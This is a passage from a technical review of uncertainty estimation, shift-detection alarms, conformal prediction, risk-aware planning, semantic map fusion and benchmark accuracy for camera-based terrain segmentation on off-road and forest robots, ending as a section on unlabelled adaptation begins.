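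They also tested measures of novelty, which did much worse. Mahalanobis distance from normal visual features caught 24 hazards, 20 of them at a site where bushes and tree trunks visibly blocked the way. At the three sites where a person drove the robot, and the danger was more often a slope or bank, it caught 4 of 81. Kang and Seo stress that novelty is not the same as hazard, since unfamiliar ground may be safe and the robot may tip over on familiar ground. An alarm built from uncertainty scores therefore can't replace a tilt sensor.

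Classical methods such as CUSUM control the average time between false alarms, while some newer methods limit the chance of ever raising one. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) shows that under this stricter limit, the detection delay must grow with the elapsed time $t$, roughly as $\ln(t/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. With $\alpha$ at 5% and 10 frames a second, $\ln(t/\alpha)$ is about two thirds larger after eight hours than after one minute. In the simulations of *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), a detector of this kind kept false alarms below the set level, and its delay grew at the expected logarithmic rate.

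A field robot that can recover from an occasional false alarm is better off with a limit on false alarms per hour. The guarantees also assume that the order of normal observations carries no information, which is untrue of video. When Kang and Seo tried an alarm of this type, it raised 2.4 to 19.6 false alarms an hour, depending on the site.

### False alarms without new terrain, and errors without an alarm

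Both methods detect changes in confidence, whatever the cause. Motion blur on a rough stretch smears the edges between classes and lowers the confidence there. Low sun washes out part of the path for as long as the robot faces it, so CUSUM keeps adding to its sum. The labels may be worse in such frames, so the alarm isn't always wrong, but the cause is the camera or the light and may disappear at the next bend.

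A change in the amount of sky in the frame can set off an alarm even when accuracy has not dropped. Suppose 5% of sky pixels and 60% of all other pixels have a confidence of at most 0.98. If the robot pitches down a slope and sky shrinks from 40% of the frame to 10%, the share of pixels at or below 0.98 rises from 38% to 54.5%. $D$ is then at least 0.165, although the trail and the labels are the same. Bar-Shalom and colleagues counted rotating a photograph by five degrees as a shift that their detectors should find, and a robot driving over roots routinely rolls that much.

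Restricting the test to the corridor removes most of the sky's effect. To check for other causes, the builder can record the robot's pitch and each frame's sharpness and brightness alongside the alarm, and see whether they changed when it fired. Adding blurred and sunlit runs to the reference also reduces false alarms, but it raises the threshold for everything else. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) describes a monitor that sorts shifts into types, and tests it on a camera-equipped robot gliding over a smooth granite table, a much easier test than a forest would be.

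The opposite failure is more dangerous. Suppose the model labels wet leaves over a ditch as road, with the same spread of confidence that it has on the reference trails. The two histograms match, so $D$ and the standardised score both stay near zero, and CUSUM never accumulates anything, even if the error lasts for a kilometre. If the confidence is unusually high, the two-sample test can detect the change because it reacts to shifts in either direction, but a CUSUM that only adds up rising uncertainty can't.

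### Rejecting pixels

A system can leave individual pixels unlabelled when their uncertainty exceeds a limit, instead of judging the whole frame. A lower limit avoids more errors but also discards more correct labels. Coverage is the share of pixels that keep a label, and risk is the error rate among them.

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off for three Cityscapes-trained networks designed in 2017 and 2018. They rejected pixels by Mahalanobis distance, computed from the class probabilities, and defined risk as one minus the IoU of the remaining pixels. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%. The table gives the coverage each network could keep at 15% risk.

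| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLabv3+, MobileNet | DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation (Karlsruhe) | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (southern Germany) | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 42.7% |
| BDD (United States) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On the BDD images of American roads, meeting the risk limit meant rejecting almost every pixel. Keeping half of the pixels meant accepting a risk of 28.6%, even with the best network. This was because the networks made more errors and the distance was worse at finding them, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.73 compared with 0.88 to 0.89 on Cityscapes. For PSPNet, a stricter limit sometimes raised the risk because it removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

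Some of the drop reflects different labelling rules, especially in A2D2, which divides several classes more finely. But Henriksson and colleagues set the candidate limits separately for each image, which they say is infeasible on a running vehicle, so a robot with one fixed limit would probably do worse. These tests all used road scenes, but the trade-off can be just as poor in wilder terrain, as the softmax results from Scotland showed.

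Coverage can also serve as an alarm. If a limit normally accepts 80% of the corridor and now accepts 55%, something has changed. Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a detector on this idea, using ten limits at once. It had an AUROC above 0.90 with 50 images for all three classifiers they tried. Using several limits can catch changes that a single limit would miss. On one set of unusual photographs, for example, coverage was normal at the loosest limit but clearly too low at stricter ones. The detector stores only ten limits and their expected coverages, so it runs quickly on a small computer.

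### What conformal prediction guarantees

Choosing a rejection limit by trial and error gives no promise about future images. Conformal prediction does, under one strong assumption. In its most common form, the model outputs a set of possible labels for each pixel, and the builder decides how often the set must contain the right one. For a target of 90%, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect $n$ labelled calibration examples that the model has not trained on.
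2. For each, compute one minus the probability the model gave to the correct class.
3. Sort these values and take the one at position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
4. For a new pixel, include every class with a probability of at least $1-q$.

With 99 examples, $q$ is the 90th smallest value. If $q$ is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A pixel with 0.50 for road, 0.35 for terrain and 0.15 for vegetation gets the set {road, terrain}. The method needs no assumption about how good the model is, because a bad model produces larger sets.

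The guarantee assumes that the new example and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the sets may miss their target coverage if new data follow a different distribution. City images and trail images are not exchangeable, so a limit calibrated on Cityscapes guarantees nothing in a forest. According to *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the sets contain the right label less often than promised when the new images are harder than the calibration images, and more often when they are easier.

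Even on familiar trails, the 90% is an average and need not hold for any particular subgroup (*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, 2026). Suppose the sets contain the right label for 95% of sky and foliage pixels but only 70% of ground pixels. If one-fifth of the calibration pixels are ground, the average is 90%. On an open track where half the image is ground, the average falls to 82.5%, although the model does as well as before on each kind of pixel. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the same effect by changing only the mix of classes in a test set.

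Calibrating each class separately addresses this. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026) tried it for segmentation, using street scenes filmed from bicycles in Lisbon, with the classes path, object and background. It retrained three networks with evidential learning. For each predicted class, it then chose the highest uncertainty limit that kept the error on calibration pixels below a target, and rejected pixels above that limit.

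The DINOv2 network met a 1% error target on paths, keeping 97.6% of the pixels with an error of 0.5%. On objects, with the same target, it kept 67% of the pixels, and 37% of those were wrong. SegFormer's error was under 1% on objects but between 35% and 98% on paths, depending on the target. This may be partly because SegFormer found only 59% of the true path pixels, and a limit on pixels labelled path can't correct those labelled as something else.

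These misses occurred on images from the same city as the calibration images. One likely reason is that the calibration pixels came from video. Millions of pixels from a few rides provide far fewer than millions of independent examples, and pixels from a new ride are not exchangeable with them. The automatic labelling, which the researchers checked by hand only on a sample, may also have introduced errors.

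The study also tested the method on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, where uncertainty was less closely linked to errors. For people, at a target of 1%, the DINOv2 network kept only 25% of the pixels, and 8% of those were wrong. The study concludes that users need to monitor and recalibrate such limits whenever the setting changes. For a forest robot, this means calibrating on labelled images from many separate trail runs and checking whether the target is met, since calibration doesn't guarantee it.

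### Testing the alarm

A test that mixes frames from the same run between calibration and evaluation will make almost any alarm look good. A more honest plan separates whole sites and seasons:

1. Divide the recordings into three groups of sites. Use one group as the reference, one to choose the pooling rule, window and threshold, and one only for the final test. At least one test site should come from a season missing in the other two groups, such as autumn leaf fall.
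2. In the test runs, mark where the ground or scene changes before looking at any alarm output. Include some runs with no change at all.
3. Repeat familiar trails into low sun, down steep slopes and at speeds that blur the image, and count the alarms on these runs separately.
4. Label a random sample of frames without an alarm by driveability level, as well as the frames around each alarm. This is the only way to find confident errors that the alarm misses.
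5. Report detections, false alarms per hour and detection delay for every site.

Results can differ widely between sites. Kang and Seo's alarm caught 60% of all hazards, but between 31% and 80% at individual sites.

Detection delay should be given in metres travelled, because the number of frames is a poor guide to safety. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports delays of under 20 frames, or one second, for a simulated car. In one second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres, while a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels almost 14.

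The tester can then check whether the delay leaves the robot enough distance to stop. Suppose unfamiliar ground enters the corridor 6 metres ahead of a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, and the alarm goes off two seconds later. The robot then has 3 metres left, so if it needs 1 metre to stop, it stops 2 metres short of the unfamiliar ground. At 3 metres per second, with the same delay, it would reach that ground just as the alarm went off.

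An average delay leaves out the changes the alarm missed, so it makes the alarm look better than it is. Kang and Seo's alarm had a median delay of 3.7 seconds on the hazards it caught, but only 22% of all hazards set it off within three seconds. A more useful measure for a robot builder is the share of all marked changes that set off the alarm while the robot still had room to stop.

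## Deciding what the robot does with uncertain perception

An uncertainty score or an alarm protects a robot only if it changes where the robot drives or how fast. The right change depends on how much harm each kind of mistake can do and on what else the robot can measure about the ground.

### From a pixel to a path

Most planners work on a map seen from above, so the software first has to place each image label on the ground. With only a camera, it has to estimate the distance from the image row, and small errors in the camera's pitch cause large distance errors far away. If the camera is 1 metre high, a pitch error of one degree shifts a point 2 metres ahead by about 9 centimetres. The same error places a point 20 metres ahead at about 15 or 31 metres, depending on the direction of the error. Robots with lidar, a laser scanner, can measure the distance instead.

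Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, describe a complete system of this kind. It runs on a two-wheeled robot from the Robotics and AI (RAI) Institute and ETH Zurich:

1. A network gives each pixel a probability $p_c$ for every class $c$. Each class has a weight $w_c$ between 0 and 1 for how suitable it is to drive on, and the pixel's traversability is $\sum_c w_c\,p_c$.
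2. Lidar measurements build a height map of 15 × 15 metres with cells 10 centimetres wide. The software projects the centre of each cell into the image and reads off the traversability and confidence there.
3. The software blends these values with what the cell already holds from earlier frames.
4. A controller reads the height and the trail area up to about 3 metres ahead, and steers accordingly.

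Many other robots assign each cell a driving cost and search for the path with the lowest total. Suppose a clear cell has a cost of 1 and an obstacle has a cost of 50, and the robot can take a direct path of 10 cells or a detour of 14. If a log lies in one cell of the direct path and the model labels it as an obstacle, the direct path's total is 59 and the robot takes the detour. If the model labels the log as road, the direct path's total is 10 and the robot drives into the log.

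The planner can also use the probability $p$ that the cell holds an obstacle. The cell's expected cost is then $1 + 49p$, and the detour has the lower cost when $p$ exceeds 4/49, or about 8%. If the model assigns only a 3% probability to the log being an obstacle, the robot still drives into it.

### Weighing a missed hazard against a needless stop

A robot that labels a log as road can break a wheel, but needless stops also cause problems. At 1.5 metres per second, a kilometre of trail takes 11 minutes. Stopping for a minute at a patch of grass every 10 metres raises that to 111 minutes. An operator who has to answer a hundred false calls may also start approving calls without looking.

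The builder can compare the two errors by measuring both in minutes lost. Suppose a crash takes 120 minutes of recovery and repair, and a stop takes 1 minute while an operator checks the camera image remotely. If the ground ahead is hazardous with probability $p$, driving on loses $120p$ minutes on average, so stopping loses less time once $p$ exceeds 1/120, or 0.8%. If the operator has to walk to the robot and a stop takes 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 8.3%.

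Most uncertainty scores are not probabilities of a hazard, so the builder has to find the matching threshold from labelled runs. Suppose 1,000 stretches of trail include 10 with a hazard that the model labels as drivable. The table compares three thresholds on the score by total minutes lost, including those from justified stops.

| Threshold | Hazards missed | Needless stops | Total cost, 1-minute stops | Total cost, 10-minute stops |
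|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 6 | 10 | 734 | 860 |
| Medium | 2 | 150 | 398 | 1,820 |
| Strict | 1 | 500 | 629 | 5,210 |

The medium threshold is best when stops are quick, but the loose threshold is best overall when they are slow, although it misses three times as many hazards. Helping the operator check images faster can therefore make the robot safer, even if the score stays the same.

This calculation is unsuitable for hazards to people, because saving time doesn't justify a higher risk of hitting a walker. The builder should first rule out any threshold that misses people too often, then use the calculation to choose among the rest.

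### Slowing, rerouting, stopping and calling a person

Slowing down is often better than stopping. In the same example, suppose slowing down adds 0.1 minutes and a collision at low speed adds 12 minutes instead of 120. Slowing down then loses less time on average than driving on once $p$ exceeds about 0.1%, and stopping loses less than slowing down only when $p$ exceeds 7.5%.

The safe speed depends on the trusted range $R$, the distance within which the labels have proved accurate enough on this kind of ground. With a reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$, the robot can stop within that range if

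$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le R$$

For a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the highest safe speed is 4.0 m/s with a trusted range of 6 metres, 2.6 m/s with 3 metres and 1.2 m/s with 1 metre. To use this rule, the builder has to measure accuracy by distance. The rule doesn't help if the model mislabels a log at every distance.

The Zurich robot reached more than 5 m/s while its controller's view extended about 3 metres ahead. To stop within that distance from 5 m/s, it would have to brake at more than 4 m/s² even if it reacted instantly, which is difficult for a bicycle on loose gravel.

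Raising the cost of uncertain cells makes the robot prefer ground it can judge better. One common rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation $\sigma$ to the expected cost $\mu$:

$$\text{cost} = \mu + \kappa\,\sigma$$

*ProTrav* (2026) tests values of $\kappa$ that correspond to one-sided confidence levels of 80% (0.842) and 95% (1.645). Suppose one route has an expected cost of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has 3.0 and 0.2. Adding $\kappa$ standard deviations to the expected cost gives the first route the lower total at the 80% level (2.84 against 3.17), but the second has the lower total at 95% (3.33 against 3.65).

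This response works only if the robot has a second route, which a narrow trail may not offer, and if uncertainty is higher where the labels are wrong. ProTrav uses uncertainty about the height of the ground and was tested in simulation. Even with $\kappa$ set to zero, the robot tilted less than it did with an otherwise similar planner, so the uncertainty penalty does not explain all of the improvement.

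Tests on real robots also support giving the planner more than a single best guess. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) combined risk estimates with a method for filling gaps in the map. Together these cut navigation errors by 80% and raised driving speed by 5%, although the result doesn't show how much each contributed. In *LeCropFollow* (2026), the planner of a robot that drives between crop rows receives both the location and the spread of the network's output. Failures caused by misread or hidden rows fell by a factor of 2.4 compared with an earlier system.

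The robot needs to stop where it can stand safely, which rules out a bend that cyclists take at speed. Once stopped, it needs a next step, because a stationary camera keeps producing nearly the same image. It could back up and look from another angle, or call a person.

Calling a person requires a radio link, someone available to answer and a clear rule for when to call. *WildOS* (2026), which tests a robot that searches for objects outdoors, has an operator intervene when the robot has made no progress towards its goal for 60 seconds and has stayed within a 10-metre radius. The operator moves it about 5 metres and hands control back. This rule detects a robot that hesitates between two routes, but it would miss one driving steadily into a bog, because that robot is still making progress towards its goal.

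### What geometry can and cannot settle

When the camera labels are doubtful, the robot can rely more on the shape of the ground. Lidar or stereo cameras can detect a log as a raised object even if the segmentation model labels it as road. This requires an accurate estimate of the robot's position and map cells small enough to show the log.

But shape alone doesn't show whether an object will give way, since tall grass and a low wall can have the same height. In field trials reported in *PIVOT* (2026), a robot that relied on geometry often needed a person to take over in grass and woods. PIVOT adds a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to judge whether the robot can push through the vegetation. With this model, the robot needed far fewer interventions but took 20.1 minutes longer. One remaining intervention occurred at a human manikin, so the system still needed a person's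 help where a mistake would matter most.

Water causes the opposite problem, because a pond can look as flat as a path. Still water may also return little of the laser light, and software that fills gaps from neighbouring cells can then record the pond as level ground. Mud and bog can have an ordinary shape and still trap a robot. The robot has to identify these surfaces from camera images, but the 19 Cityscapes classes include neither water nor mud. A robot's lidar and driving-trained model can therefore both indicate that it is safe to continue.

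### Carrying uncertainty from frame to frame

A map can store how reliable its labels are, so that a doubtful frame changes it less than a clear one. Kim, Seo and Min (2024), in *Evidential Semantic Mapping in Off-road Environments with Uncertainty-aware Bayesian Kernel Inference*, did this with a network trained by evidential learning. The software transfers the class probabilities $p_i^c$ and the uncertainty $u_i$ from the image to each lidar point $i$. Every map cell keeps a running total for each class $c$:

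$$\alpha_c \leftarrow \alpha_c + \sum_i k(d_i)\,p_i^c$$

The weight $k$ falls from 1 to 0 as the distance $d_i$ between the point and the cell grows to a radius that shrinks with the point's uncertainty $u_i$. The method discards the most uncertain 10% or 30% of points, depending on the dataset, and sets the radius for the rest to $\ell\beta e^{1-\gamma u_i}$, where $\ell$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. With the settings for the team's own dataset, a point with no uncertainty affects cells up to 82 centimetres away, and one with an uncertainty of 0.5 affects cells up to 18 centimetres away.

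The team tested this on its own off-road recordings with segmentation networks trained on different data. The table gives mIoU in percent. The baseline is S-BKI, an earlier mapping method that treats all labels as equally reliable.

| Training images for the network | Baseline | Evidential mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Same off-road dataset | 61.9 | 67.8 |
| Part of that dataset | 57.7 | 61.0 |
| RUGD | 39.4 | 42.0 |
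| RELLIS-3D | 22.0 | 21.8 |

The gain shrinks as the labels get worse, and disappears for the network trained on RELLIS-3D. A likely reason is that the network's uncertainty also becomes less informative when the images differ greatly from its training data. A network trained on Cityscapes may benefit just as little, since Cityscapes shows city streets, while RELLIS-3D is at least an off-road dataset.

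With the matching training data, the method also made the map's uncertainty more useful, lowering the Brier score (the average squared difference between a cell's confidence and whether its label is correct) from 39.7% to 12.5%. But discarding uncertain points can leave holes in the map. On RELLIS-3D, the filter alone reduced the share of test points covered by the map from 96.7% to 95.5%, and adding the variable radius raised it to 96.9%. The builder has to decide whether the robot may enter any holes that remain.

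A successor, *E2-BKI* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), first groups nearby points into ellipsoids. These can stretch along a path, so that the path's label spreads forwards more than sideways into the grass. When two neighbouring ellipsoids have different labels, the software deletes the observation made from farther away if that distance is more than 2.5 times the other. On RELLIS-3D, mIoU rose from 45.1% with the 2024 method to 47.3%. IoU for puddles, which geometry often misses, rose from 39.8% to 44.8%. On the team's own dataset, mIoU fell slightly, from 71.9% to 71.5%, although the map covered more of the scene. E2-BKI produces about five maps a second on a laptop processor, so a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 28 centimetres between updates.

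*Lightweight Uncertainty Quantification with Simplex Semantic Segmentation for Terrain Traversability* describes an uncertainty score that takes less computation and that a map could use. The method adds a small module to an existing network, which turns the 256 features at each pixel into five numbers. Each of six terrain classes has a fixed prototype in this five-dimensional space, and the prototypes are all equally far from one another. A pixel far from every prototype gets a high uncertainty score. The module has 1,285 weights, compared with 11.9 million in the whole network.

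In the paper's test of how well the score separates RELLIS-3D images from images of fog and fire, the AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.478 for the standard score. For driving images from KITTI, the two scores' AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.859 and 0.853. The test counted every pixel in the unfamiliar images as uncertain, including ordinary trees and grass. The method scores each frame separately, and the paper leaves tests on a robot to future work.

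The Zurich robot uses a simpler form of fusion. If a cell holds traversability $v$ with accumulated evidence $W$, a new observation $o$ with confidence $c$ changes it to

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{c}{c+W}\,(o - v)$$

The software reduces $c$ for distant cells, skips pixels with a confidence below 0.5 and limits the evidence $W$ to 4. Suppose a cell containing a log has a traversability of 0.9 and the maximum $W$, and new frames give it 0.1 with a confidence of 0.8. Its traversability falls below 0.5 after four frames, or about 0.13 seconds at 30 frames a second. The limit on $W$ allows this quick correction, but it also allows four wrong frames to overwrite a correct cell.

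This confidence comes from a second output of the network, which reconstructs the image features. Poor reconstruction suggests that the pixel is unfamiliar. Jenelten and colleagues trained their network on 200 Cityscapes images with three classes and tested it on Lost and Found. It labelled 35.0% of obstacle pixels as traversable, compared with 60.2% for DeepLabV3+ and 69.4% for SegFormer-B0. The reconstruction-based confidence reached the target true positive rate of 95% at a threshold of 0.72. Softmax confidence reached it only at 1.0, the top of its scale, which leaves no room to adjust the threshold.

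### Why repeated views do not cancel a shared error

Combining frames removes errors that vary at random, such as a patch of blur. But if the model mistakes the texture of a log for road, it will probably make the same mistake in the next frame. The usual way to combine frames multiplies their class probabilities, as if each frame were independent evidence. Correia Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping*, give an example with two classes and 50 nearby views, each giving the second class a probability of 0.51:

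$$\frac{0.51^{50}}{0.51^{50} + 0.49^{50}} \approx 0.88$$

The map's confidence reaches 88% although no single view contains much evidence. If each frame gives the label a probability of 0.6, confidence reaches 98% after 10 frames. A robot that processes 10 frames a second as it approaches a mislabelled log would therefore be almost certain of the wrong label after one second.

Averaging the probabilities keeps the confidence at 0.6, which the planner can use as a sign of uncertainty, but the map still labels the log as road. Calibrating the network on single images doesn't solve the problem either. In tests on indoor scenes, temperature scaling lowered SegFormer's per-pixel calibration error from 0.124 to 0.114, but the error of the finished map barely changed, from 0.451 to 0.450. When Correia Marques and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the best-calibrated maps, the map error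 fell to 0.176. This requires labelled maps, which a builder would have to make for the forest.

The robot can also give uncertain views less weight. *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (Morilla-Cabello, Mur-Labadia et al., 2023) estimated uncertainty from 32 dropout runs per image. With a network trained on one indoor dataset and tested on another, the weighting raised mIoU from 25.8% to 30.0% but lowered the IoU for televisions from 31.9% to 12.6%. Weighting also can't correct an error that the network makes with low uncertainty in every view. For that, the robot needs different evidence, such as lidar measurements, a view from the other side or a cautious touch with a bumper.

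### The Zurich trail tests

Jenelten and colleagues tested their robot on a mountain-bike trail in Zurich over four days in April and May. They report six successful runs out of 79, chosen because together they cover the trail, so 6 out of 79 is not the success rate. The six runs total 946 metres, driven at an average of 3.26 m/s. They do not include the longest run, which was 242 metres. The median run was about 74 metres, excluding the second day, and only two of the 79 runs ended with the robot balancing on the spot.

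For the other three days, the team sorted the 67 runs that ended in failure by their main cause:

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Robot left the trail | 23 |
| Wheel slipped on dry gravel | 20 |
| Robot hit a root, thin trunk or other narrow obstacle | 14 |
| Vegetation or missing data spoiled the height map | 10 |

The first group includes both control errors and cases where the perception system marked too much ground as trail, but the paper doesn't give separate counts. Errors in the map were therefore the main cause of between 10 and 33 failures. Most of the narrow obstacles were too small to appear in the height data the controller received.

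The robot misread vegetation mainly because of its geometric map. Each map cell stores the greatest height measured in it, so trees and dense branches appeared as walls across the path, and tall grass that the robot could have ridden through appeared to narrow or block it. At high speed the robot leans back, which tilts the lidar upwards and leaves fewer measurements of the ground. Switching to geometry whenever the labels are doubtful would not have helped in these cases.

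The camera labels also got worse as the trees grew new leaves. Between 8 and 24 April, the share of the driven path that the system marked as untraversable rose from 3% to 12%. The median run fell from 77 to 25 metres on the lower part of the trail and from 25 to 6 metres on the upper part. The team stopped testing after 10 runs, recorded new images, retrained the network and added software to fill gaps in the map. On the next test day, the medians were 74 metres on the lower part and 90 on the upper. Several things had changed at once, so the recovery can't be credited to the new images alone.

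The tests show that 16 days of plant growth can make a familiar trail look different enough to cause trouble even for this network, which learned from images of trails. They don't measure how a driving-trained model would perform.

### Trials with walking robots

In other forest trials, a person stayed close to the robot throughout. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) describes missions in which a safety operator followed the robot with a remote control, and the number of interventions was the main measure of success. Most plots in the first campaign, in Finland, were flat with little undergrowth, and missions covered up to 600 metres, but one robot still got stuck in a bog.

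The choice of site affects such results. *DigiForest* (2026) reports four autonomous missions of about eight minutes each in a Swiss forest. The team chose a plot with less undergrowth and tall grass than the others, because plants about as high as the robot, around 60 centimetres, made walking harder. A low number of interventions there is weak evidence of how the robot would cope with the rest of the forest. *ForEnt* (2026) instead collects recordings of a walking robot getting caught in vegetation or stuck on forest terrain, which builders can use to test whether a perception system would have warned in time.

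### What safety standards ask

The ISO 18497 series covers farm machinery with automated functions, which has much in common with a forest robot. Part 2 (ISO, 2024), on obstacle detection, includes a section on the operational limits of perception and supervisory systems. Part 3 (ISO, 2024) sets out design principles for preventing a machine from unintentionally leaving its autonomous operating zone, and covers the safety information the manufacturer should provide.

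A robot's operational design domain includes light, weather and vegetation as well as the boundary it must stay inside. A position check can't detect that the camera images no longer resemble the training data. In Zurich, the robot was on the same trail on 24 April as on 8 April, so a position check would have found nothing wrong. The builder therefore needs a separate requirement that limits how far the robot may travel before it responds to such a change in the images.

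## Adapting or replacing the model

If a driving-trained model makes too many errors on a trail, a team can retrain it, adapt it, or replace it with a large pretrained model. These options differ most in the trail data they require.

| Option | Needed from the trail | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | labelled images | training continues with the correct label for each pixel |
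| Unsupervised adaptation | unlabelled images | training continues with targets that software generates |
| Domain generalisation | nothing | training covers a wider range of conditions from the start |
| Zero-shot use of a pretrained model | nothing | the weights stay as they are |

Whichever option the team chooses, it still needs some labelled trail images to test the result.

### Fine-tuning on off-road labels

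Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on new labelled images. The builder first replaces the last layer, because the new class list differs from the 19 Cityscapes classes. With 256 features per pixel and three driveability levels, the new layer has only 771 weights, while a large network has tens of millions.

Training only the new layer is quick and less likely to overfit a small set of images, but the layer can only use differences that the features already contain. Training the whole network can change the features, but with few images the network may overfit to the particular trails they show.

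*RMAE-ProGRess* (Bhurtel and Rawat, CVPR 2026) compared the two approaches on RELLIS-3D. Freezing the encoder and training only the decoder gave an mIoU of 53.18%, while training both gave 56.90%. In the SAX test, however, freezing a DINOv2 backbone gave better results at every site except Cityscapes itself. The findings are compatible because all of RELLIS-3D comes from three trails on one campus, so its test images look much like its training images. Fine-tuning the whole network seems to help most when the robot will operate where the labelled images were collected.

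Labels from the site can make a model much more accurate. On the Brazilian dirt roads described earlier, the best locally trained network was far more accurate than any of the Cityscapes models. Labels from other off-road places also help, as the mixed-dataset driveability training did on Freiburg Forest.

Some off-road datasets are too small for training. Mortimer and colleagues consider Freiburg Forest and TAS500 mainly useful for evaluation, and say that YCOR has too few annotations for large-scale training, although it covers four locations. The remaining options for training are RUGD, RELLIS-3D, GOOSE and the newer, larger collections.

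The study closest to what a robot builder would do is *Cross-Dataset Evaluation of Visual Semantic Segmentation Models for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, by Pascual-Hernández, Paniego and colleagues. They fine-tuned published Cityscapes weights on RELLIS-3D, GOOSE, or both. They trained some models on the original class lists and others on a coarser list shared by both datasets. With the shared list, a model can be scored on the dataset it was not trained on.

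The models were trained with light image alterations for tests within one dataset and strong ones for tests across datasets. A comparison of the two kinds of test therefore mixes the effect of a new place with that of different training. The weights for all of these models are published, so a team can run them on its own trail images before labelling any for training.

### Current accuracy on off-road benchmarks

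Bhurtel and Rawat trained 16 existing networks and their own, ProGRess, on RELLIS-3D and RUGD. The encoder of ProGRess comes from a masked autoencoder, a network that learned general visual features by filling in hidden patches of unlabelled images. The table gives mIoU in percent for some of the networks.

| Network | Weights, millions | RELLIS-3D, 18 classes | RUGD, 22 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
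| ProGRess, 12-layer encoder | 104 | 57.41 | 45.63 |
| ProGRess, 8-layer encoder | 75 | 57.14 | 41.34 |
| Swin-B with UPerNet | 121 | 53.86 | 41.76 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 82 | 51.51 | 43.69 |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 63 | 46.98 | 29.97 |
| OCRNet, HRNet | 70 | 46.55 | 27.16 |

These scores are far below the 84% that SegFormer reached on Cityscapes in 2021, even though every network trained on the same kind of scene it was tested on. The choice of network also matters more on RUGD, where SegFormer-B5 beat DeepLabV3+ by almost 14 points, than on RELLIS-3D, where the gap was 4.5 points.

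Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one network is better than another. Bhurtel and Rawat added the validation images to the training set and reported the best score each network reached during training. They presumably chose that score using the test images, which would make all the scores slightly too high. The training setup also affects the scores. OCRNet with HRNet scored 46.55% in the table, but Jiang and colleagues reported 51.6% for the same design on RELLIS-3D, a gap larger than ProGRess's lead over Swin-B.

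*GOOSE-M2F* (Lingam, 2026) adapts Mask2Former and reports about 68.5% mIoU on GOOSE's detailed class list, a score taken from a public challenge leaderboard. Kim, Lee and An (2025) reported 88.8% for an entry to the 2025 GOOSE challenge, but on the validation images, so the two figures do not show which network is better.

### Why merged class lists give higher scores

ProGRess with the 8-layer encoder scored 57.14% on the 18 classes of RELLIS-3D. When Bhurtel and Rawat trained and tested the same design on the same images with the classes merged into six, it scored 78.95%. Merging the classes made the task easier, so the 22-point gain does not mean the design got better at perceiving terrain.

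Merging classes raises the score in two ways. First, mistaking one class for another in the same group no longer counts as an error. Suppose an image has 60 grass pixels and 40 bush pixels, and a model labels 10 of the grass pixels as bush and 20 of the bush pixels as grass. The IoU is 50/80, or 62.5%, for grass and 20/50, or 40%, for bush. Merging the two into a single plant class raises the IoU to 100%.

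Second, merging often combines common classes with rare ones that the model almost never detects. With 18 classes, each class with an IoU of zero lowers the mIoU by up to 5.6 points. If logs share a class with trees, a model can miss every log with almost no drop in mIoU.

Merging classes into broader groups raises the score only slightly if rare classes keep their own group. Lingam's network scored about 71.6% on the coarse GOOSE list, three points more than on the detailed one. Its IoU was 91.0% for road and 78.9% for terrain, but 33.9% for water and 0% for animals.

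Class lists can also differ in ways that the number of classes doesn't show. *Knowledge Distillation for Semantic Segmentation* gives three examples of how off-road datasets divide the ground: into road and grass; into rough trail, smooth trail and traversable grass; or, in GOOSE, into 11 classes. A network's score of 80% on the first list is little help in predicting its score on the third. Even within one list, the network with the best average may not be the best on every surface. ProGRess led the six-class comparison, but its IoU on bumpy ground was 46.65%, compared with 56.49% for FastSCNN, a small network built for speed.

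### Transfer from one off-road place to another

Bhurtel and Rawat also took networks trained only on RELLIS-3D and tested them on RUGD images, using 14 classes that both datasets have. ProGRess had the highest mIoU, at 21.01%, and DeepLabV3+ had the lowest, at 12.31%.

ProGRess still recognised grass and sky, each with an IoU of 62%, but its IoU was 13% for bushes, 5% for asphalt and 0% for water. None of the six networks tested had an IoU above 0.01% for people. People may be rare in the test images, which would make that figure less certain, but a robot could not rely on any of these models to avoid a walker.

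The 14 classes do not include RUGD's dirt, gravel or mulch, so the 21% figure does not cover the surfaces that make up most trails. It is still the clearest evidence that off-road training in one place does not prepare a model for off-road scenes in general.

*Multi-resolution and multi-domain analysis of off-road datasets for autonomous driving* also found that networks had limited ability to transfer, even between similar-looking places. It trained networks on each of two off-road datasets from nominally similar environments and tested them on the other.

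### Adapting with unlabelled trail images

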